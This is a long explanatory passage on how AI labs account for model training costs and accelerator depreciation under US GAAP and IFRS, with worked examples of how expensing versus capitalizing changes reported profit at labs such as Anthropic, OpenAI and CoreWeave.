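# Accounting for AI training costs and chip depreciation, and its effect on AI labs' incentives

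## Basic terms: how a cost reaches the profit figure

Companies that build artificial intelligence pay for it long before they earn anything from it. A lab trains a model months before customers use it, and a cloud company buys chips that it will run for years. Accounting rules, and the estimates managers make under them, determine when each payment reduces reported profit. The sums are large enough for the timing to matter. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) observes that the yearly charge for equipment is becoming one of the largest expenses at the companies that own the big data centers.

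### One server in three statements

Suppose a company buys a server for $60,000, pays in full on delivery and expects to use it for six years. The server brings in $30,000 of cash a year from customers. This example leaves out electricity, wages, interest and tax to keep the arithmetic short.

The balance sheet lists what the company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single day. Assets minus liabilities is the shareholders' share. On delivery day the company has $60,000 less cash and $60,000 more equipment, so its total assets stay the same and it has made no loss. The company has capitalized the cost, which means it records the cost as an asset and charges it against profit later.

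The income statement subtracts a company's costs from its revenue to show its profit over a period, usually a quarter or a year. The company expects to use the server for six years, so it deducts a sixth of the price, $10,000, as an expense each year. Accountants call this expense depreciation and the six years the server's useful life. For an intangible asset, such as software or a patent, they call the yearly expense amortization.

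The cash flow statement records money coming in and going out. It shows the whole $60,000 leaving in the first year, under investing activities. Depreciation involves no payment, so the company adds it back to profit when it calculates the cash from its operations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, explains this step in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007).

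| Year | Change in cash | Depreciation | Reported profit | Book value at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | +$30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | +$30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | +$30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | +$30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | +$30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Total | +$120,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | |

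In year one the company correctly reports a profit of $20,000, even though it has $30,000 less in the bank than when it started. A company that keeps buying servers can report profits for years while its cash falls. *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities*, from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, warns that even a profitable company can fail to generate enough cash to pay its bills.

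Expensing, the alternative to capitalizing, means charging a cost against profit in the period the company incurs it. Companies expense most wages and electricity bills. If the company had expensed the server, it would have reported a loss of $30,000 in year one and a profit of $30,000 in each of the next five years. Total profit over the six years is $120,000 under either method.

### The estimates behind the charge

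The last column of the table is book value, the asset's cost minus the depreciation charged so far. Book value can differ from the market price because depreciation spreads a past cost over time and doesn't track what a buyer would pay today, as the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) stresses in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* A two-year-old server with a book value of $40,000 might sell for $50,000 in a shortage, or for $15,000 after a better chip comes out.

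Managers choose an asset's useful life. Under both US GAAP (the accounting rules for US companies) and IFRS (the rules in most other countries), it is the period over which the company itself expects to use the asset, so Cooper argues that two companies can give the same server different lives without either being wrong. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip with a four-year life costs $10,000 a year. Stretching the life to eight years halves that charge and raises profit, "though nothing real has changed". Investors and the companies that own AI chips disagree about how long the chips stay useful.

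Managers also estimate residual value, the amount they expect to recover at the end of the useful life, and depreciate only the rest of the cost. If a second company buys the same $60,000 server but plans to sell it after three years for $24,000, it depreciates $36,000, or $12,000 a year. That yearly charge is only a fifth higher than the first company's, even though the server's useful life is half as long.

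Sometimes the estimates turn out to be badly wrong. Suppose that after two years the server has a book value of $40,000, but newer chips have driven rental prices down, and the company expects to get only $25,000 more from using and eventually selling it. Under US rules, as Rajgopal sets out the test, a company must record an impairment, or write-down, when the undiscounted cash it expects from using and disposing of equipment is less than the equipment's book value. It writes the equipment down to fair value, meaning what a buyer would pay. If the server's fair value is $18,000, the company takes a charge of $22,000 at once and depreciates the remaining $18,000 over the four years left. The charges still add up to $60,000. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so a few obsolete servers in a busy data center may never cause a write-down.

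### Operating profit, EBITDA and the bottom line

"Profit" can refer to several lines of the income statement. A worked example in the SEC's *What is an income statement?* starts with revenue of $835,000. Subtracting $250,000 for the direct cost of what the business sold leaves a gross profit of $585,000. Subtracting operating expenses of $210,000 leaves an operating profit of $375,000. After $7,000 of interest and $77,000 of tax, net income is $291,000. An AI lab's direct cost, or cost of revenue, includes inference, which means running a trained model to answer paying customers' requests. Research is an operating expense, so it is deducted after gross profit.

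EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, so it includes neither the $60,000 that the company paid for its server nor the $10,000 yearly depreciation charge. This omission is large for a business built on equipment, such as CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $1.51 billion, a margin of 59%. Its adjusted operating income, which subtracts depreciation, was $128 million, a margin of 5%, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). Both adjusted figures also exclude items such as pay in shares. Net interest expense was another $640 million, and CoreWeave had a net loss of $626 million for the quarter, as reported in Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026).

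Net profit can also mislead, because it includes changes in the value of financing instruments. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies. About $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes (debts that turn into shares) and other financing instruments, and involved no payment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), explains that the notes had become more costly on paper because Anthropic's value had risen. Over the same nine months, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. Operating profit therefore shows the effect of training and chip costs better, because it includes both and leaves out the changes in the notes' value.

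### The cost of a model and the cost of a chip

The debate about AI companies' accounts involves two costs. The first is the cost of producing a model, including computing power, staff and data, most of which a lab treats as research and development. The second is the cost of accelerators, the chips built for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are equipment. US rules generally require a company to expense research costs as they arise, but let it capitalize equipment it can reuse for other work.

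The two costs overlap in the depreciation charge. *Research and development* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, reproduces the US rule that depreciation on equipment used for research is itself a research cost. Researchers' salaries and the services a company buys from others for its research are also research costs.

A lab that owns the $60,000 server described earlier records $10,000 of depreciation on it in each of the first two years. If the lab spends all of the first year training a model on the server, that year's $10,000 is a research expense. If it switches the server to answering customers' requests in the second year, that year's $10,000 is part of cost of revenue. Depreciation reduces operating profit by $10,000 in both years, but it reduces gross profit only in the second.

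The estimate of how long hardware will last therefore changes the reported cost of a model. If the lab assumed the server would last four years instead of six, a year of training on it would cost $15,000 in depreciation instead of $10,000. "Expensing" also means something different for a lab that owns chips than for one that rents them. A renter that pays $18,000 for a year's use of such a server charges all $18,000 to that year. The owner has paid $60,000 in cash but charges only $10,000 to the same year, even though both labs expense their research in full.

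### Who bears which cost

Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. By Global Data Center Hub's reading of the prospectus for its stock market listing, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its computing and infrastructure expense for the period. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it has also contracted for computing that runs on Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX. Anthropic pays a bill for this rented computing, and the supplier records the depreciation. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips more directly, an arrangement somewhere between renting and owning.

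Suppose the renting lab pays its $18,000 to a cloud company that owns the $60,000 server. The cloud company has $18,000 of revenue and $10,000 of depreciation, which leaves $8,000 before power and other costs. If it shortens the server's useful life from six years to five, its depreciation rises to $12,000 and its margin falls to $6,000. The lab still pays $18,000, since the cloud company's new estimate can affect the lab's costs only through the price in the next contract. Adding the lab's computing bill to the cloud company's depreciation counts part of the server's cost twice.

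Some companies bear both costs. Alphabet offers its TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs to cloud customers and uses the same infrastructure for its own AI research, according to its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Meta also owns AI chips but, as Rajgopal notes, does not rent computing power to outsiders, so it has to recover their cost through its own business. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are the hyperscalers, the very large operators of data centers. Anthropic's cloud suppliers also compete with it and need computing power for their own AI products.

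CoreWeave is one of the neoclouds, a newer group of companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Neoclouds have little besides their chips and the debt that paid for them, so they lack the advertising, software or retail income that a hyperscaler can use to absorb a bad estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's interest bill was five times its adjusted operating income.

### From accounting to behavior

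The useful life a company chooses for a $60,000 server does not change the cash it has already paid for it. A longer useful life in the published accounts also does not by itself change a US company's tax bill, because US companies calculate tax depreciation under separate rules. Tax depreciation does affect cash, because it is deductible. A faster deduction makes an asset more valuable to its buyer, and a purchase more likely, as Penn State World Campus' *Cost Recovery* explains. Tax incentives for buying chips therefore work through cash and should be considered separately from the effects of reported profit.

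Accounting does not change the cash a lab has already spent, but it could affect how the lab raises money, how soon it releases a model, and what it discloses about its spending on safety. Investors or customers may judge the lab by its reported profit, which depends on how it spreads its costs. Lenders and shareholders may set their terms by operating profit, EBITDA or the assets on the balance sheet, so the accounts may affect the lab's access to finance. Managers may have pay or budget targets tied to a measure that includes some costs and leaves out others.

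Accounting also affects what outsiders can see. Anthropic reports its computing and infrastructure expense on one line that covers more than serving customers, so readers cannot calculate a gross margin from it, as Sacra points out. Suppliers' accounts provide little of the missing detail. Google's and Amazon's agreements to supply Anthropic are the largest of their kind, but each appears in the supplier's filings only as part of a bigger total, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

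## Accounting rules for the cost of training a model

US GAAP has no rule specific to training an AI model, so a lab has to apply older rules on research and software. Deloitte's *Generative AI software* confirms that these rules cover a company developing its own foundation model. Under them, a frontier lab will usually expense nearly all of its training cost, though the reasons differ between steps of a project.

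The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US GAAP, did not clarify how its software rules apply to training a model when it revised them in September 2025. Some people who commented on the draft had asked, but the Board declined to answer because it considered the question beyond the scope of the project, according to FASB's *Intangibles—Goodwill and Other—Internal-Use Software (Subtopic 350-40)* (2025). The question was fair because the original rules date to 1998, according to KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025), and the "training costs" they require companies to expense are the costs of teaching employees to use a new system.

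### Which rule covers which model

FASB publishes its rules in the Accounting Standards Codification, or ASC. Three parts of it matter for a US lab. Under IFRS, a single standard, IAS 38, covers the same topics.

| Rule | What it covers | When capitalizing can begin |
|---|---|---|
| ASC 730 | Research and development | Never for the work itself, only for purchased assets with another future use |
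| ASC 350-40 | Software for a company's own use, including software it offers only as a hosted service | When management has committed the money and completion is probable |
| ASC 985-20 | Software for sale or license to customers | When the company has shown that the product is technologically feasible |
| IAS 38 | Intangible assets, including research and development | When a development project meets six conditions |

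ASC 350-40 covers "internal-use software". The category includes payroll systems, but also any software that customers can reach only on the company's servers, as KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) explains. A phone app doesn't change the category if it does little or nothing without a connection. Some AI applications with millions of outside users therefore count as internal-use software. If a lab also licenses copies of its model for customers to run on their own machines, the model is no longer solely for internal use, and ASC 985-20 applies.

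Suppose a lab plans a model that it will offer only as a hosted service. It experiments for a year, buys data and does one large training run. It then fine-tunes, tests and releases the model, and later retrains it.

### Experiments and data

An AI lab starts developing a model by testing designs, data mixtures and training settings on a small scale. US GAAP has required companies to expense research and development since 1974. According to KPMG's summary of the R&D standard, ASC 730, research is a planned search for new knowledge that may lead to a new or better product. Development turns such findings into a plan or design, and includes building and testing prototypes. The lab's small-scale experiments are research, so it expenses researchers' pay and computing costs as it incurs them.

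*How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, distinguishes a company still finding out whether an approach will work from one carrying out a plan it knows will work. A company can't go back and capitalize its early experiments, even if the final model goes into service.

As an exception, ASC 730 lets a company capitalize assets it buys if they have an "alternative future use", so a lab can usually capitalize its servers. The company must actually expect to put the asset to that other use, and the asset must be fit for it in its present condition.

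Data is harder to classify because the treatment depends on how the lab can use it and plans to use it. Suppose the lab pays $30 million for three years' use of a news archive. If the license allows use in several models and the lab plans to do so, the archive is an asset and the lab amortizes $10 million a year. If the license covers only one research project, the lab expenses the full $30 million at once.

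For a hosted model, KPMG's treatment also depends on when the lab buys the archive. If the archive has no use beyond this one model, the lab expenses it when the purchase comes before the project qualifies for capitalization. After that point, the lab adds the purchase to the cost of the software. An archive with several uses is always an asset, but its amortization is an indirect cost, so the lab can't add it to the cost of the model. The same purchase can therefore be accounted for in three ways, depending on the license and the date.

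Crowe warns that a company risks a material misstatement if it buys data during research and later says it bought the data for a finished product, unless it documented that purpose at the time. The exception also does not cover the lab's own work on data. In a research program, the lab expenses the cost of collecting, cleaning and labeling data, even when it pays an outside firm to do the labeling.

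### The final training run

After the experiments, the lab commits a large cluster of accelerators to one full-scale run. Under ASC 350-40, a lab that has not yet adopted the 2025 changes starts capitalizing costs when three conditions hold. First, it has finished the preliminary stage of the project, in which it compares alternatives and establishes that the necessary technology exists. Second, management has authorized the project and committed the money. Third, it is probable that the lab will complete the software and use it as intended.

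A lab could argue that a final run meets all three, because it has fixed the design and the data, committed the money and completed similar runs before. For companies that fine-tune an existing open model, Crowe generally puts the starting point at the time when the company has chosen the base model, method and dataset and approved the project. A full training run looks similar if its method and dataset are already settled.

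It is difficult to predict whether a model will work "as intended". A lab can use smaller runs to forecast a large model's average prediction error, but they predict much less reliably whether the model will write dependable code or carry out long tasks. If the lab needs those abilities to sell the model, it can be confident of finishing the run without knowing whether it will have a product.

Even if a run passes this test, the lab may be able to capitalize little of its cost, because ASC 350-40 allows only direct costs. KPMG counts depreciation on servers as indirect unless the company has dedicated them to the software project, and it treats cloud computing fees the same way. Labs often move accelerators between experiments, training and serving customers' requests. Crowe is somewhat more permissive. It accepts usage logs as evidence of a particular run's computing cost, but recommends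 expensing all of that cost if the tracking is too poor to separate one use from another.

Whether a lab can trace computing costs to a training run also depends on the form of its contract. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* covers AI coding tools, but its reasoning also applies to training. A company can trace the cost to a project if it pays for each unit it uses, or prepays for units it expects to use up. A fixed fee that is the same regardless of usage is overhead, and dividing it by usage doesn't make it a direct cost. By this reasoning, a lab with a take-or-pay commitment (a contract that requires payment whether or not it uses the capacity) could trace the cost of a run if it expected to use nearly all the capacity, but probably not if it expected to leave much of it idle.

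If a training run fails and completing the software is no longer probable, the company must write the unfinished software down to fair value less selling costs and recognize the loss immediately. FASB presumes that this value is zero unless the company can show otherwise.

### The 2025 amendment

FASB's amendment, ASU 2025-06, removes the project stages from ASC 350-40. The stages were designed for companies that plan, build and test software in sequence, but most developers now repeat all three in short cycles. A company must still capitalize software costs only after management has committed the money and it is probable that the software will be completed and used as intended.

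The amendment also defines when completion is not probable. A company can't start capitalizing while there is "significant development uncertainty", which exists in either of two situations:

- The software has novel or unproven functions, and the company has not yet resolved the uncertainty about them through coding and testing.
- The company has not settled the most important things the software needs to do, or keeps revising them substantially.

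FASB illustrates the effect with a company that builds software with a novel function. Management approves the budget on February 1 of the first year, but the company doesn't resolve the uncertainty until March 1 of the third year. It completes testing on April 1, when capitalizing must stop, so it capitalizes the costs of only one month out of 26 months of work. FASB acknowledged that companies may expense most of the cost of novel software under the new rule, and called this a reasonable outcome.

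For a frontier model, the amendment shifts the earliest starting point from before the final run to somewhere near its end. A lab can test partly trained versions, but it can hardly show that a new ability works before the model has it, and by then the lab has used most of the computing. The second situation is also common, since a lab may decide what to offer customers only after it sees what the model does well. A company that fine-tunes an existing model for a defined task, using established methods, has less uncertainty to resolve and could start earlier.

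The amendment takes effect for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2027, which means 2028 for a company that reports by calendar year. Companies may adopt it earlier, from the start of any fiscal year. They can either apply it to new costs only, restate earlier years, or use a method between the two. Under this third method, a company removes from its balance sheet the capitalized costs of unfinished projects that fail the new test and deducts them directly from shareholders' equity, so these costs never appear as an expense in any income statement.

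### Fine-tuning, testing, release and retraining

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data or tasks, which gives a model particular skills or behaviors. Crowe bases the accounting treatment on the purpose of each run. A company expenses trial runs that explore which method or dataset works. It may capitalize production runs that follow a documented method, once the project has met the conditions for capitalization. Trial and production runs can be hard to separate at a frontier lab, because researchers often adjust the method in response to each result.

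The amended rule also splits testing costs. A lab expenses tests that show whether a new function works, because they come before capitalization can begin. It may capitalize later tests that confirm a working model is ready for customers. Safety tests can fall into either group.

The lab must stop capitalizing when it has completed all substantial testing, even if it launches the model months later. From then on, it amortizes the capitalized costs over the model's useful life.

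ASC 350-40 also requires a company that replaces old software with new to expense the old software's remaining book value as soon as the new software is ready for use. This would matter to a lab that releases models often. If the lab still had $60 million of a model on its balance sheet when a successor replaced it, the lab would have to expense the whole $60 million at that point.

The accounting for retraining depends on whether the model can do something it couldn't do before. A lab that teaches a text model to interpret images has added a function and assesses the project afresh, while a lab that only updates the model's knowledge is doing maintenance and expenses the cost. KPMG also doesn't count changes that only make internal-use software more efficient or extend its life as added functions, so a retraining project that halved the cost of running a hosted model would not qualify on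 that ground alone.

### Models that customers run themselves

A lab that sells or licenses copies of its model follows ASC 985-20, which dates from 1985. It expenses all development costs until it establishes technological feasibility, meaning that it has done enough design, coding and testing to show that the product can meet its specifications. It can demonstrate this with a detailed program design, in which it has already resolved any high-risk features, or with a working model. A "working model" here is more than a prototype: it is a version of the software that performs all the major planned functions and is ready for customers to try.

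Developers who work in short cycles rarely complete a detailed design, so they generally rely on a working model to show feasibility. For AI, Crowe expects evidence across the full range of intended performance, because a system with variable output can look good in a few favorable demonstrations. Developers therefore tend to establish feasibility shortly before release, which leaves little time to capitalize costs.

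According to KPMG, once capitalization begins, ASC 985-20 allows a company to capitalize indirect costs, such as a share of general computing infrastructure, which ASC 350-40 excludes. Companies told FASB that they struggled to understand why similar projects are accounted for differently depending on how customers receive the software. The 2025 amendment makes the two rules more similar by delaying capitalization for novel hosted software, but leaves both in place.

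### The international rule

IAS 38, the IFRS standard on intangible assets, splits a project into a research phase and a development phase. A company expenses all research. It must capitalize development costs from the moment it can demonstrate six things:

1. Completing the asset is technically feasible.
2. The company intends to complete it and to use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
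4. The asset will probably generate economic benefits, for example because a market for its output exists.
5. The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish.
6. The company can measure the cost reliably.

A company must capitalize development costs once all six criteria are met, but managers judge when that happens, so they have some choice in practice. A company that can't separate research from development must treat the whole project as research. Companies also can't later capitalize costs they have already expensed.

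The first and fourth conditions are the obstacles for a frontier model, because a lab may not be able to show before the run ends that the model will work well enough to sell. The lab would then expense most of the same costs as under US GAAP. IAS 38 treats purchased data differently. It has no test of alternative future use, and a company generally capitalizes an intangible asset that it buys separately, even for research. IFRS also permits a company to include depreciation on equipment used for development in the cost of the resulting asset. A lab that met all six conditions before its final run could therefore capitalize more of its computing costs than ASC 350-40 would allow for a shared cluster.

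### How much a lab could capitalize

Labs could most plausibly capitalize the final training run, but it is a small part of their research spending. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Most of the rest went into exploratory work, which all of these rules treat as an expense.

A lab that spends $1 billion on research computing in a year, divided the same way, could capitalize the full $100 million cost of the final run under the most favorable reading of the current US rule. If it resolved the uncertainty about the model's abilities three-quarters of the way through the run, it could capitalize only $25 million. If it needed the finished model to resolve that uncertainty, it could capitalize none of the run, though perhaps some later fine-tuning and testing. In every case it would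 expense at least $900 million.

Epoch AI's estimate covers one lab in one year and leaves out staff and data costs. A lab that put a larger share of its computing into final runs would gain more from capitalizing. But that share would have to be several times higher for the choice of rule to affect most of the lab's research spending.

### What the labs do

The public evidence on the largest US labs is indirect, but it suggests that they expense training costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, includes accounts prepared under US rules. According to Global Data Center Hub's figures, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was more than half of its revenue in the first half of that year. This expense would probably be smaller if the company had capitalized much of its training cost. Anthropic may still have capitalized a modest amount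 of software cost, which would be covered in its accounting-policy note.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, whose reporting the Financial Times verified, and not through an SEC filing. Expensing training costs would produce a gap like this at a lab that pays for training well before the resulting sales, but so would a high cost of serving customers. The headline figures aren't detailed enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

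SpaceX, the owner of xAI, is a US company and faces the same three US rules. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) are listed in Hong Kong, where companies use IFRS or local standards modeled on it. Only the companies' accounting policy notes, not the rules alone, can show how each of these three treats its final training runs.

### The case for each treatment

The main argument for capitalizing is that a lab pays for a model before the model brings in revenue. Expensing puts the cost in one year and much of the income in the next, so a growing lab can report losses even if every model eventually pays for itself. FASB considered requiring companies to expense all software costs, but dropped the idea after the people it consulted broadly agreed that software becomes an asset at some point in its development.

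The treatment of acquisitions strengthens this argument. According to KPMG, a company that buys another business records the acquired research assets on its balance sheet. If one lab bought another halfway through a project, the buyer could record the unfinished research as an asset, even though the lab that did the work had expensed it.

Investors who spoke to FASB generally opposed any large increase in capitalization because it would make earnings harder to compare. Some regarded spending on revenue-producing software as a recurring operating cost, which describes training costs at a lab that has to train a new model every year to keep its customers. Capitalizing those costs would also keep them out of EBITDA permanently, since EBITDA excludes amortization. Many investors said they would deduct capitalized costs from current earnings themselves if they knew the amount.

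Supporters of expensing also argue that research is uncertain. Critics can reply that uncertainty justifies expensing costs only until a project has been shown to work. This reply is strong for ordinary software, where much of the coding comes after that point, but weaker for a frontier model, because the lab spends most of the money before it knows whether the model works.

The short life of models is a weaker argument for expensing training costs. If a model stays competitive for a year, the lab could amortize its cost over that year. For a model released in July, half the capitalized cost would still fall in the next calendar year. A short life does make capitalizing less useful, though, because the lab soon expenses the full cost either way.

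The strongest objection to capitalizing training costs is the discretion it would give managers. They would decide when a model's abilities had been proven, which runs belonged to the project and how long the model would remain useful. An auditor would find each of these judgments hard to check, and a lab preparing to sell shares would have a reason to make them all optimistically. Expensing removes these choices, but managers can still improve reported profit by postponing a run or cutting research. That could do more harm than an optimistic estimate, because it changes the work the lab does.

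On balance, expensing suits frontier training better, though there is a reasonable case for capitalizing routine fine-tuning with a known method and a defined use. Companies that expense training can still tell investors what a model cost. Some early supporters of expensing suggested to FASB that companies could disclose their investment in software separately. The objection was that this would be costly, because companies would still have to track the costs of each project.

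## How expensing and capitalizing change a lab's reported profit

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint how a growing lab can report losses even though its models earn more than they cost to train. In his example, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a $1 billion model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third.

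Amodei called the example "cartoonish" and left out the cost of inference. The figures are not Anthropic's. The version below counts only training costs and adds a fourth year, 2026, in which the third model earns $20 billion and the lab spends another $10 billion on training.

### Four years under each method

The table shows the lab's profit if it expenses training costs and if it capitalizes them, amortizing each model's training cost in equal yearly amounts from the year the model starts earning. All figures are in billions of dollars.

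| Year | Training cost | Revenue | Profit, expensed | Profit, capitalized (one-year life) | Profit, capitalized (two-year life) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | −8 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 2026 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 14.5 |

In 2025 the lab earns $2 billion in revenue from its second model and spends $10 billion training its third. If it expenses training costs, it deducts the third model's cost from that revenue and reports a loss of $8 billion. If it capitalizes them with a one-year life, it instead deducts the second model's cost of $1 billion and reports a profit of $1 billion.

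Because the lab pays for training as it goes and has no other costs, its cash changes each year by the profit it reports when it expenses training. By the end of 2025 it has needed $8.9 billion from investors or lenders, although it would have reported total profits of $1.1 billion if it had capitalized training costs and written them off over one year.

In 2026 expensing and one-year amortization both give a profit of $10 billion. Expensing deducts the $10 billion the lab is spending on its fourth model, while one-year amortization deducts the $10 billion it spent on the third.

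Spreading each model's cost over two years raises the 2026 profit by $4.5 billion, to $14.5 billion, because the lab deducts half the cost of the second model ($0.5 billion) and half the cost of the third ($5 billion). If revenue and training cost stay the same in 2027, the lab deducts $5 billion for each of two $10 billion models, and its profit returns to $10 billion.

If the lab capitalized training, its EBITDA for 2026 would be the full $20 billion of revenue, whichever life it chose.

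### The rule for the gap

The gap between the two methods follows from the book value of the lab's models, or unamortized training cost. During a year, new training adds to this balance and amortization reduces it:

closing balance = opening balance + training cost − amortization

Capitalized profit is revenue minus amortization, and expensed profit is revenue minus training cost. Subtracting the second from the first cancels revenue:

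capitalized profit − expensed profit = training cost − amortization = change in unamortized training cost

With a one-year life, the unamortized balance at the end of each year from 2023 to 2026 is $0.1 billion, $1 billion, $10 billion and $10 billion. It rises by $0.1 billion, $0.9 billion, $9 billion and zero in those years, matching the gaps between the two profit columns. With a two-year life, the balance rises from $10.5 billion to $15 billion in 2026, which accounts for the extra $4.5 billion.

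The gap depends on how fast training costs grow. In every row of the next table, the lab spends $10 billion on training this year. Each model earns twice its cost the following year, and the lab amortizes the cost over that same year. The figures are again in billions of dollars.

| Training cost compared with last year | Last year's training cost | This year's revenue | Profit, expensed | Profit, capitalized | Gap |
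|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 1 | 2 | −8 | 1 | 9 |
| Four times | 2.5 | 5 | −5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Double | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The same | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Half | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | −10 |

When training costs are growing fast, a lab spends far more on its next model than it amortizes on its last one, so capitalizing gives a higher profit than expensing. When spending is steady, the two amounts are equal and both methods give the same profit. When spending falls, capitalizing gives the lower profit, because the lab is still amortizing an older, more expensive model.

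The table also shows that an expensing lab whose models each earn twice their cost reports a loss whenever its training spending more than doubles in a year. If each model earned five times its cost, the lab could increase that spending up to fivefold in a year without reporting a loss.

Computing spending at Anthropic and OpenAI has recently grown more slowly than the tenfold rate in Amodei's example. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These figures include inference, so they are only a rough guide to training. If training costs grew at the same rates, the gap would be three-quarters of the year's training cost at Anthropic and two-thirds at OpenAI, compared with nine-tenths in Amodei's example.

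If the lab in the example stopped training after 2026 and its fourth model earned $20 billion in 2027, it would report a profit of $20 billion for 2027 under expensing and $10 billion under capitalizing. Its total profit for the five years would be $21.1 billion either way.

### If the largest model fails

Amodei described two ways the growth in training costs could end. Models may become too expensive to scale up further, leaving the lab with a large and very profitable business. Or models may stop improving, in which case the lab may have spent a lot on a last model that brings in little revenue.

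Suppose the $10 billion model earns nothing in 2026 and the lab stops training. If the lab expenses training costs, it reports zero profit for 2026, because it charged the whole cost in 2025. If it capitalizes them with a one-year life, it writes off the model in 2026 and reports a $10 billion loss, right after its best year so far. The total loss since 2023 is $8.9 billion under both methods.

If the lab recognizes the failure in its 2025 accounts, the write-off turns that year's $1 billion profit under capitalizing into a $9 billion loss. If it recognizes the failure in 2026 and spends another $10 billion on a replacement that year, both methods show a 2026 loss of $10 billion, which comes from the cost of the replacement under expensing and from the write-off of the failed model under capitalizing.

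Expensing records the training cost earlier than capitalizing does, but it doesn't show whether the model will fail. The lab reports a loss of $8 billion for 2025 whether the third model goes on to earn $20 billion or nothing. Investors would need evidence about the model, such as early sales or test results, to tell a good investment from a bad one.

Because training spending grows so quickly, whether the lab earns it back depends mostly on the last model. By the end of 2025 the lab has spent $11.1 billion on training, but only $1.1 billion of that went into models that customers have paid to use. The success of those first two models is weak evidence that the lab will earn back the other 90%.

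Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic's spending plans are relatively cautious because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained that a lab has to buy the next year's computing power before it knows what demand will be. If it buys too little, it is very profitable but has no computing power left for research, and if it buys too much, it has plenty for research but makes a loss.

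In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Merrill (2026) models a lab whose customers each adopt an LLM only once it reaches a certain quality, so spending more on training attracts more customers but raises costs. Merrill finds that current spending trends fit profit-maximizing behavior only under the most permissive assumptions, in which computing power is the limit on training. They don't fit if data is the limit or if hardware stops improving.

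### Each model as its own business

Amodei argued that a lab's yearly losses are misleading because each model, treated as a separate company, makes money. In his view, the lab looks unprofitable because it is always developing a more expensive model while the last one pays off. Collison suggested that models were paying back their costs in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to confirm a figure but said the business looked "very viable" model by model.

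The one-year capitalized column in the first table uses the same reasoning, which is useful for judging whether past training was worth its cost.

The argument depends heavily on inference costs, which the 2025 example leaves out. A model that earns twice its training cost still loses money if inference takes more than half of its revenue. In the interview with Patel, Amodei gave a new example that includes inference. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and it earns $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. In the year the model earns that revenue, the lab also spends $10 billion training the next one, so it would report a loss of $7 billion if it expensed training.

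In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of Epoch AI tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They counted all of OpenAI's products during those four months because the company doesn't publish revenue for each model. Using press reports and company statements, they estimated revenue of about $6 billion and inference costs of about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of around $2 billion.

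OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development between the release of its previous reasoning model, o3, in April and the launch of GPT-5. By this measure, GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost before OpenAI replaced it. Staff, marketing and administrative costs would have used up roughly all of the gross profit before counting any research spending.

The gross margin in this estimate is about 30%, and the margin alone can determine whether a model earns back its training cost. The model in Amodei's 2025 example costs $10 billion to train and brings in $20 billion of revenue. At a 30% margin, that revenue would leave $6 billion to cover the training cost, for a loss of $4 billion. At the 75% margin in his later example, it would leave $15 billion, for a profit of $5 billion.

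### Which costs belong to a model

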